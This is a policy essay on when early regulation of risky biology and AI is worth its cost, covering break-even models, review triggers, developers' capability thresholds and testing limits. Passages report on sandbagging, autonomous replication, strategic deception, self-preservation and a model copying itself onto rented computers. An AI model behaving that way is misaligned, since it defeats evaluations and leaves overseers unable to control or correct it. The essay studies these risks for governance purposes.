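Germany's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether such rules work. A 1900 law required scientists who wanted to work with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state licence. Morse writes that Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but introduced no new biosecurity legislation. Someone like Harris would have needed a licence there decades before the United States had a rule about buying plague bacteria. Nobody can count the people whom the requirement deterred, and there may have been none. The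 same doubt applies to the seven years without a reported theft in America, because incidents can be absent even when a rule is useless.

Records of near misses would help. American laboratories filed 639 reports of select agent releases between 2004 and 2010, far more than the number of accidents that became public scandals. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses that would include laboratory work done with AI. The registry could record which safeguard stopped each accident or theft that nearly happened, such as the supplier's employee in Harris's case who thought the caller sounded suspicious, but it could not count people who read the rules and gave up.

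## Calculating when early review is worth its cost

Nobody can count the accidents that an early rule prevents, so we can't tell from the historical record whether acting early is worthwhile. But a simple mathematical model can show which assumptions the answer depends on.

Suppose a predicted danger has a probability p of being real and would do harm valued at H if nobody regulated it. A government can write rules now. These rules cost C in staff, delays and forgone research, whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, they avert a fraction a of the harm. Alternatively, the government can wait and write rules only if the danger turns out to be real. The later rules cost C′ and avert a fraction b, which is usually smaller than a because some of the harm happens before they take effect.

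The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the rules plus the harm they fail to avert:

- Acting early: C + p(1 − a)H
- Waiting: p(C′ + (1 − b)H)

Setting the two equal gives the break-even probability, above which acting early is cheaper:

p* = C / (H(a − b) + C′)

The numerator is the cost of acting early. The denominator is what acting early saves if the danger is real, namely the extra harm averted plus the cost of the later rules.

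### Three invented cases

All the figures in this table are invented. H is $100 billion throughout, and C′ equals C.

| Measure | C | a | b | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | $200 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | About 0.7% |
| Ban | $20 billion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Review, where later rules work nearly as well | $200 million | 0.5 | 0.45 | About 3.8% |

In the first case, early review averts $30 billion more harm than later rules would and saves the $200 million those rules would cost, so the break-even probability is 0.2 divided by 30.2, or about 0.7%. The break-even probability for the ban is about 60 times as high. Someone who thinks the danger has a 5% probability should support the review in either case and oppose the ban.

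Assuming that a ban averts no more harm than a review is a little unfair to the ban. If the ban averted 95% of the harm and later rules averted none, its break-even probability would fall to 17%, which is still far above the review's. But that probability is high because the ban is costly. A ban on making mirror organisms would cost very little today, since nobody is known to be trying to make one, so its break-even probability would be closer to the review's.

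The third case shows the effect of reversibility. Later rules work nearly as well as early ones when the damage is slow, visible and repairable, as with car exhaust. They avert much less when the harm copies itself or spreads in less than the two or three years that detailed safety rules in biology have mostly taken. Collingridge claimed that control becomes more expensive with time, which means that C′ is larger than C. Doubling C′ lowers the ban's threshold from 40% to 29% but hardly changes the review's.

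Early rules can also be worse than later ones if regulators guess wrongly about what to control. In that case a is smaller than b, and acting early is not justified at any probability unless the later rules would be far more expensive.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The formula assumes that the government chooses once and learns nothing afterwards unless the danger appears. In practice it can take a provisional step, learn more and choose again. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of quasi-option value, the value of postponing an irreversible decision when more information is coming.

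OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that nobody could restore after clearing it. If people leave the forest alone for now, they will later learn whether it is valuable. Keeping it for good will turn out to be worth either 320 or 60 in total, and clearing it at that later date will be worth 140. Suppose for simplicity that the high and low values are equally likely. A government that had to commit now to keeping the forest would expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. A government that waited could keep the forest if it proved valuable and clear it if not, so it would expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. The chance to learn before deciding therefore adds 40 to the expected value.

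Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result. If K is the later benefit of keeping the land and D the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today, then

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the result of learning first and then choosing. The second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns first can always ignore the information and make the same choice. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk.

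Developing the land now may still be better than waiting, since the benefits in the meantime may be larger than the option value. Waiting also doesn't help if it produces no information, as the OECD chapter points out. The effect of option value may also be modest. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the chapter, quasi-option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

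### Delaying the technology or delaying the rule

In the forest example, development is the irreversible step, so the option value favours delaying it. But a rule can be irreversible too. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Companies cannot recover the money they spend on equipment to comply with a rule that proves needless, which is a reason to delay the rule, while pollution that stays in the environment is a reason to adopt it sooner.

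Pindyck's worked example is a policy that costs $2 billion and ends a source of pollution. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the government should adopt it at once. But the damage is equally likely to be $10 or $30 per ton per year, and the government will know which in ten years. Waiting, and then adopting the policy only if the damage is high, is better by $87 million. This result depends on the pollution dispersing at 2% a year. If it disperses at only 1%, the damage is harder to undo, and adopting the policy immediately is better by $162 million.

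Greater uncertainty, by contrast, favors waiting in this example. If the damage could be either nothing or $40, with the same average as before, waiting is better by $506 million, and it is still better when the pollution disperses slowly. Waiting helps only when the news is good and the government avoids a needless expense, so the better the news could be, the more waiting can save. Deep uncertainty is therefore not always an argument for acting early.

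The example assumes that the whole cost of the policy is sunk, which is not true of most reviews. A funder that stops reviewing grant applications stops paying the reviewers, although it cannot recover the months that applicants have lost. Releasing a self-spreading gene drive, however, may be permanent, so option value favours reviewing gene drives now and delaying their release. It would favour delaying the rule if the rule made laboratories close and specialists leave the field, and the technology was easy to withdraw. AI includes both reversible and irreversible releases, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

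### Whether anyone learns by waiting

Delaying a technology has option value only if people can learn about its dangers without using it. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and distinguishes it from learning by doing, which requires real-world use.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. (These figures are also invented, with no discounting.) A regulator who will learn nothing should allow the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If a first period of full use will show whether it is harmful, and people can then abandon it, a trial is worthwhile if that probability is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period for the chance of a safe benefit in the second.

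The table gives Gans's results for the first period, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | If they can abandon the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

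Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and the argument for learning by doing is a good one for those harms. A laboratory can measure how well a model writes essays, but it can't easily show what happens to schools when every pupil has such a model. The argument fails where a single trial could cause a catastrophe, because the damage in the first period would be too large for any later benefit to outweigh.

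Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) assumes that society learns as time passes and finds that adoption should be gradual. It also finds that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt more slowly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. They propose that a regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. They prove that this gives society the best worst-case result, even if the regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly how far the company's interests differ from the public's. The cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would have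 no reason to abandon later. The argument still holds if the company goes slower than the cap, because this preserves the option to stop.

A review that clears a project one stage at a time works in a similar way, so the result gives some support for staged approval over a single yes-or-no decision. But the model has only one company, which always knows at least as much as the regulator. With several rivals, some of them abroad, a cap on one may let another take the lead.

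### Where the numbers can mislead

The break-even formula uses a probability, so the earlier objections to such numbers apply, but the probability does not have to be exact. On the invented figures, an expert who puts the danger at 2% and one who puts it at 20% should both support the $200 million review and oppose the $20 billion ban.

Cheap measures have break-even points below 1%, and nobody can tell from track records which forecasters are reliable about events that rare. If one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 3%, they will disagree about whether the review is worth its cost, and data are unlikely to settle it. But the government can make the review cheaper. At $20 million, the break-even point falls below 0.1%, and both experts should accept the review.

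A rule that lasts longer than planned costs more than its supporters expect. Suppose the $200 million pays for ten years of review, but the review lasts 40. The cost is then $800 million before discounting, and the threshold rises from 0.7% to 2.6%. The threshold for a ban that lasts four times as long as planned rises from 40% to 73%. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to be "stickier" than people expect. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that in models of environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. He re-examines that result for damage with a tipping point. The case for an early rule is therefore much stronger if the rule expires unless it is renewed.

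When work moves abroad, a national rule can avert a smaller share of the harm. If this halves both a and b, the review's threshold roughly doubles to 1.3% and the ban's rises to 57%. Halving both equally understates the ban's threshold, since researchers are more likely to leave a country that forbids their work than one that only requires them to submit a form. Winter and Bullock think AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so they doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-run risk. This objection is weaker for mirror organisms, since there is no known work on them to move abroad.

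A very large H causes the worst problem because it can outweigh every other term in the calculation. If the harm is $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, the probability needed to justify the $20 billion ban falls below 0.07%. This is the modern Pascal's wager that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

Part of the answer is to count large benefits as well as large harms. Winter and Bullock accept that an infinite loss would in theory outweigh any finite benefit, but they are not convinced that the risks of advanced AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Suppose a banned technology had a 1% chance of preventing a disaster as large as the one it might cause. The ban's expected harm would then rise by 1% of H, and its threshold would stay above 3% however large H became. This is a serious argument in favor of AI, but a weak one in favor of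 mirror bacteria, which offer so little benefit.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

People who give overwhelming weight to a possible disaster often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its strongest form, anyone who wants to do something new must prove that it is safe, and the government restricts it even if nobody can show that harm is likely.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids every option. A slow drug regulator, for example, protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from them. The principle seems to favor one choice only when people overlook the risks of that choice. Sunstein calls one common cause of this mistake "system neglect", the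 failure to consider all the effects of a regulation. Supporters of the strong principle consider H but leave out C.

Milder versions avoid this mistake. According to Winter and Bullock, the European Union's version weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating, much like an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Sunstein later defended two narrower principles. The first, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006), applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is. They should then buy an "option" to prevent the harm later, much as an investor pays a small sum for the right to act in the future. Early review fits this description well because it costs something now and leaves the government with staff, information and legal powers it can use if the evidence gets worse.

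The second principle is to take precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate how much a possible catastrophe matters, even given its low probability. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits far off. Finally, risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

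The first two grounds are compatible with the break-even formula, which is one way of correcting both errors. The third challenges the formula, because a government facing real uncertainty has no probability to compare with the threshold. Guarding against the worst case is sensible if only one of the options could lead to catastrophe, as seems true of mirror organisms. If both the technology and its absence could lead to catastrophe, as Winter and Bullock argue about AI, the rule leads to the same paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong principle.

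Neither principle determines how much to pay for an option, but the formula can give a maximum if someone supplies a probability. At a probability of 1%, and with the other figures from the first invented case, early review is worth up to about $300 million.

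## Choosing what triggers a review, and testing for it in AI models

A trigger is the condition that brings a project or an AI model under review. A review that could be worth $300 million is worth much less if its trigger selects the wrong projects. Rule-makers can choose from six main kinds of trigger, and each misses some dangers and catches some harmless work.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Dangers it misses | Harmless work it catches |
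|---|---|---|---|
| Named items | The US list of select agents | Anything new or left off the list | Safe work on listed agents, such as improving a diagnostic test |
| Properties | Experiments expected to make a pathogen spread more easily | Results that nobody expected | Work that merely sounds similar, such as flu surveillance in 2014 |
| Computing power | Biological AI models trained with more than 10²³ calculations | Small models with one dangerous skill | Large models with no dangerous skill |
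| Precursor milestones | The first mirror ribosome | A route that avoids the milestone | Work that needs the precursor for another purpose |
| Measured capability | An AI model that passes a test of laboratory skill | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Models that do well in the test but not in practice |
| Expected capability | A forecast that AI progress will double in speed | Surprises | Models that never reach the forecast level |

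Lists of organisms are the easiest trigger to follow, because anyone can look up an organism. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless advise against using them to test AI. Biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms to create new traits, so a dangerous construct may not belong to any listed species. A list can also make people less watchful for anything not on it. Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, where police and export officials need something definite. For AI models, they want evaluators to assess what a model enables people to do, starting with anything that could cause a pandemic.

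The US government's 2024 policy on risky pathogen research used a trigger based on properties. Its strictest category covered experiments that could turn a pathogen into a pandemic threat, whichever pathogen the researchers started with. This kind of trigger doesn't leave out any species, but someone has to predict an experiment's result before it is done. The applicants usually make the first prediction, and they may lose months if they predict danger. That may be one reason the 2017 framework led to so few reviews.

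The amount of computing power used in training is a reasonable trigger for a reporting duty but a poor one for anything stricter. Its advantage is that developers know the figure before training starts. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers had to tell the Commerce Department about models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10²³ calculations. Pannu and colleagues note that developers have since built genetic models above that line. Nobody has to report them, because the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. A fixed threshold also misses a growing number of dangerous models every year, because developers learn to get the same ability out of less computing, as DeepSeek did with R1.

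The decision points that Evans and colleagues suggest for mirror biology are precursor milestones. Such milestones work well when there is only one route to the danger. A regulator who wanted a milestone for gene drives in 2010 would probably have chosen redirecting natural cutting enzymes, which was then the main difficulty. CRISPR made that step unnecessary. In AI for biology, a dataset may be a better milestone than an invention. Pannu and colleagues describe the shortage of functional data (measurements of what genes and proteins do) as a barrier to more capable models. A government could therefore start watching for a capability when someone proposes to collect the data a model would need to learn it.

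Measured capability and expected capability are the triggers most directly tied to the danger. The leading AI developers rely on these two, which are also the hardest to apply.

### The developers' thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could be dangerous even inside the company. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

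A danger gets onto this tracked list if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put five others on a list for further research:

- long-range autonomy, meaning work over long periods without supervision
- sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in tests
- autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help
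- the undermining of safeguards
- nuclear and radiological dangers.

These conditions resemble the test for admitting a hypothesis to review, but requiring a danger to be measurable leaves the capabilities that are hardest to test for without a threshold. One of them, sandbagging, would make the tests for all the others unreliable.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", including one for harmful manipulation. By contrast, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework a few months earlier. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests with an alert set below the critical level, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that level.

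Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. It meets the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research, for now only on AI.

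The companies define similar dangers differently.

| Developer and date of text | Help with biological weapons | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, for people with basic training who want to make a known threat | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: full automation, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
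| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Progress well above historical rates, or full automation of any AI research team at similar cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Twice the normal rate of progress, or replacement of all research staff at competitive cost |

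If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's, but judged only by speed, it would be far from OpenAI's Critical level.

Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. Until February 2026 it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it leaves nobody bound to take the strictest measures.

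### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

The threshold for automated AI research has been difficult to apply from the start. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with an old one is a useful trigger because nobody has to prove that a capability is absent.

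In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of its researchers' productivity. Twice as many good ideas may not produce twice the progress. Under this definition, one year must bring as much progress as two normal years. If a normal year multiplies effective computing, which combines the gains from more hardware and better methods, by nine, a year of doubled progress multiplies it by 81.

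Under the July text, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it would "observe or expect" such a doubling. The pace must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

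The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the figures in a private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

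Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, as METR's broader study shows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

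On the main measure, an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it in the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

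Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it announced its decision in documents for investors. Zinner compares the versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past.
- On 9 November, in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
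- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not by what it had observed from current ones.

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

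Anthropic had a good reason to base its decision on what it expected rather than what it had observed. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a company that insisted on observed results could also have argued for months about whether it had crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

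The declaration's weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Public data are a poor substitute. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

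A check by METR is still better than none. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation and could not have compelled the company to show it anything.

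The declaration commits Anthropic to fairly mild measures. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. The plan does not include a pause, although Anthropic says it remains free to make one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. An unverifiable forecast is an acceptable trigger for measures like these, because a false alarm would do little harm. Such a forecast would be a weak basis for a government order to stop work, and an even weaker basis for a company's assurance that it has not reached a threshold.

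### Why a negative test proves little

An AI model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, illustrates this with lying. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, researchers know it can lie, but if it never lies, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

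Testers can calculate how much doubt remains after a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it fails 60 times in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when p is 4.9%. A model with a true success rate of nearly 5% would therefore have a one-in-20 chance of failing all 60 attempts and appearing harmless. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit: after n failures and no successes, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If CFG's hundred tests produced no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

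A success rate of about 5% can still be dangerous, because somebody with bad intentions can try again. At 4.9% per attempt, 20 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This matters most where a failed attempt does the attacker no harm and goes unnoticed, as in much computer hacking, and less in a laboratory, where each attempt takes weeks and uses up materials.

The rule also assumes the attempts are independent, and often they are not. If the 60 attempts are ten tries at each of six tasks, and a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, the testers have closer to six independent results. Six failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%.

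Nearly all tests for dangerous capabilities are proxy tests, and a model may fail the proxy because the testers used it badly, an error that more attempts don't remove. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. It judged the resulting risk to be low. The company had also promised a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power could become dangerous. It dropped the margin because nobody could predict capabilities that confidently.

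Proxy tests can also overstate a model's capabilities, because the model has memorised similar questions or the test leaves out the hardest part of the real task. Testers can correct this mistake more easily than an underestimate, since a positive result gives them something to investigate.

CFG concludes that governments should not rely on testing alone and should also use other measures, such as liability for developers. It quotes the British government's AI institute, which refuses to designate any system as "safe". Reviewers can allow for the limits of testing by asking developers for good evidence that a capability is absent, including the number of attempts and the methods used. Poor testing then counts against the developer. If reviewers asked only for evidence that the capability is present, they would let through models that had been tested badly. Requiring evidence of absence does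 mean that some harmless models will get unnecessary safeguards.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best-designed test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology produced a negative result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that relied on the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material, which makes the trial a proxy test of the dangerous capability. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking outcome afterwards.

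In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of about one person. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this was not quite statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

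The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Models had already outscored most expert virologists on written questions, so the result also shows that written tests may reveal little about laboratory skill. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion, and the pooled range includes both a small negative effect and more than a doubling.

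The age of the models limits the result even more. They were more than half a year old when the study came out in February 2026 and about a year and a half old by December. Researchers have to repeat the trial for newer models, but developers release models faster than researchers can recruit participants, run the laboratory work and publish.

### The evidence for loss of control

Some AI dangers are even harder to test for, because the capability would be fully visible only in a catastrophe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how good the evidence is for one such danger, loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The paper concentrates on systems that resist correction and leaves out the slower process in which people hand over more and more decisions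 to AI.

The October 2026 assessment covered eight properties that would contribute to such an outcome, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and drew on 19 recent studies that had looked for them. Three of its authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote and used the combined ratings to place each property on a scale from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible", with "speculative" for evidence too weak or mixed to point either way.

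Overall, they found loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Six of the eight properties got the same rating. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern that artificial prompts had suggested. Autonomous replication was only "speculative", because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring "weakly plausible".

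No study got the top rating for how well its results apply outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a responsible researcher cannot let a model make a real escape attempt. If they are right, a rule that requires "highly plausible" evidence may never take effect, even if the danger is real.

The modest overall rating deserves some trust because the likely biases would have raised it. The authors chose studies partly for their influence, and influential studies tend to have alarming results. Three of the six authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. However, the studies covered models only up to mid-2025, so the rating may be out of date in the same way as the novice trial.

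Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in testing, without dismissing the danger or being alarmed by it. They want more realistic test environments, reporting of incidents after release, and independent evaluators. They also want regulators to prefer tests of how a model behaves to questions about what it knows of itself, because memorised answers make the results of those questions hard to interpret. In their view, regulators should not take resources from better-established risks, but they also should not demand the same standard of evidence for every danger, because some are by their nature harder to demonstrate. This supports a reporting duty and funding for testing, but not a ban, which Uuk and colleagues do not ask for.

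### If-then schemes and their critics

Thresholds are most useful when someone has decided beforehand how to respond to each one. An if-then commitment names a capability and the measure that will follow if it appears. The RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) applies this idea to AI tools that biologists use for design and prediction. It links hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and then to policy responses, including preparations that governments can make before a tool reaches a threshold. According to the report, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way.

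The design of virus variants that escape existing immunity is one example. When Pannu and colleagues listed AI capabilities of concern, it was the only one that researchers had fully achieved and validated. The "if" would have to specify how much better the tool is than older methods, for how dangerous a group of viruses, and how much expertise the user still needs. The capability alone is not enough to trigger a review, because vaccine developers want the same predictions. Before any tool reaches the threshold, a government could fund safe tests and decide who will run them and which researchers may have access to the tool. The "then" might be a review before release, with access afterwards only for verified users.

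Academic groups often publish their biological tools for anyone to download. A response that starts after publication comes too late, so the threshold has to apply to tools that are still under development. This means acting partly on expectation, as Anthropic did. The threshold also works only if developers test their tools. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have promised to evaluate their models before release, but Pannu and colleagues knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

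Experts at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported if-then thresholds and wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, accept that if-then commitments avoid the problem of predicting when a capability will arrive. But they object that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a developer has crossed one. They argue that without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure usually defeats voluntary restraint. Governments that disagree about where a threshold lies, or whether a company has reached it, may also fail to act together.

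The events at Anthropic support most of this. Two organisations with access to the same private data could not settle whether the company had crossed its threshold in July, and the public had far less information. Different thresholds can be reasonable while nobody yet knows which definition is best, but a government cannot enforce three definitions of the same danger at once. A law could set one definition as a minimum and give an outside evaluator the right to see the evidence, so that access no longer depends on an invitation.

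Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should spend less effort ranking dangers and more working out what they could do in a crisis. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government did not plan for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms. For AI, they suggest imagining a specific event, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers. Officials can then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal power it would need to have the computers switched off.

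They tried the method on four kinds of crisis, including loss of control and AI-assisted biological attack. Their small team rated only 13 of 65 possible government powers, so they treat the ranking as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered. Existing agencies seemed able to handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but much less of a loss-of-control crisis.

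## Running the review: the US policy on high-risk biology of July 2026

A review needs people to examine each project, a deadline for their decision and a way to check that researchers keep their promises. The 12-page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out all three for biology. It is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments on germs and toxins and requires case-by-case review of others that might prove dangerous. The policy is a condition on federal funding, not a law, so a company that pays for its own research can ignore most of it.

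The policy grew out of *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 5 May 2025. Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to produce new rules. OSTP took 441 days, and the suspension continued in the meantime.

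Both documents also cover research abroad. The policy bars federal funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern, such as China. Before agencies pay for risky work in other countries, they must check the laboratory's oversight.

### Seven outcomes

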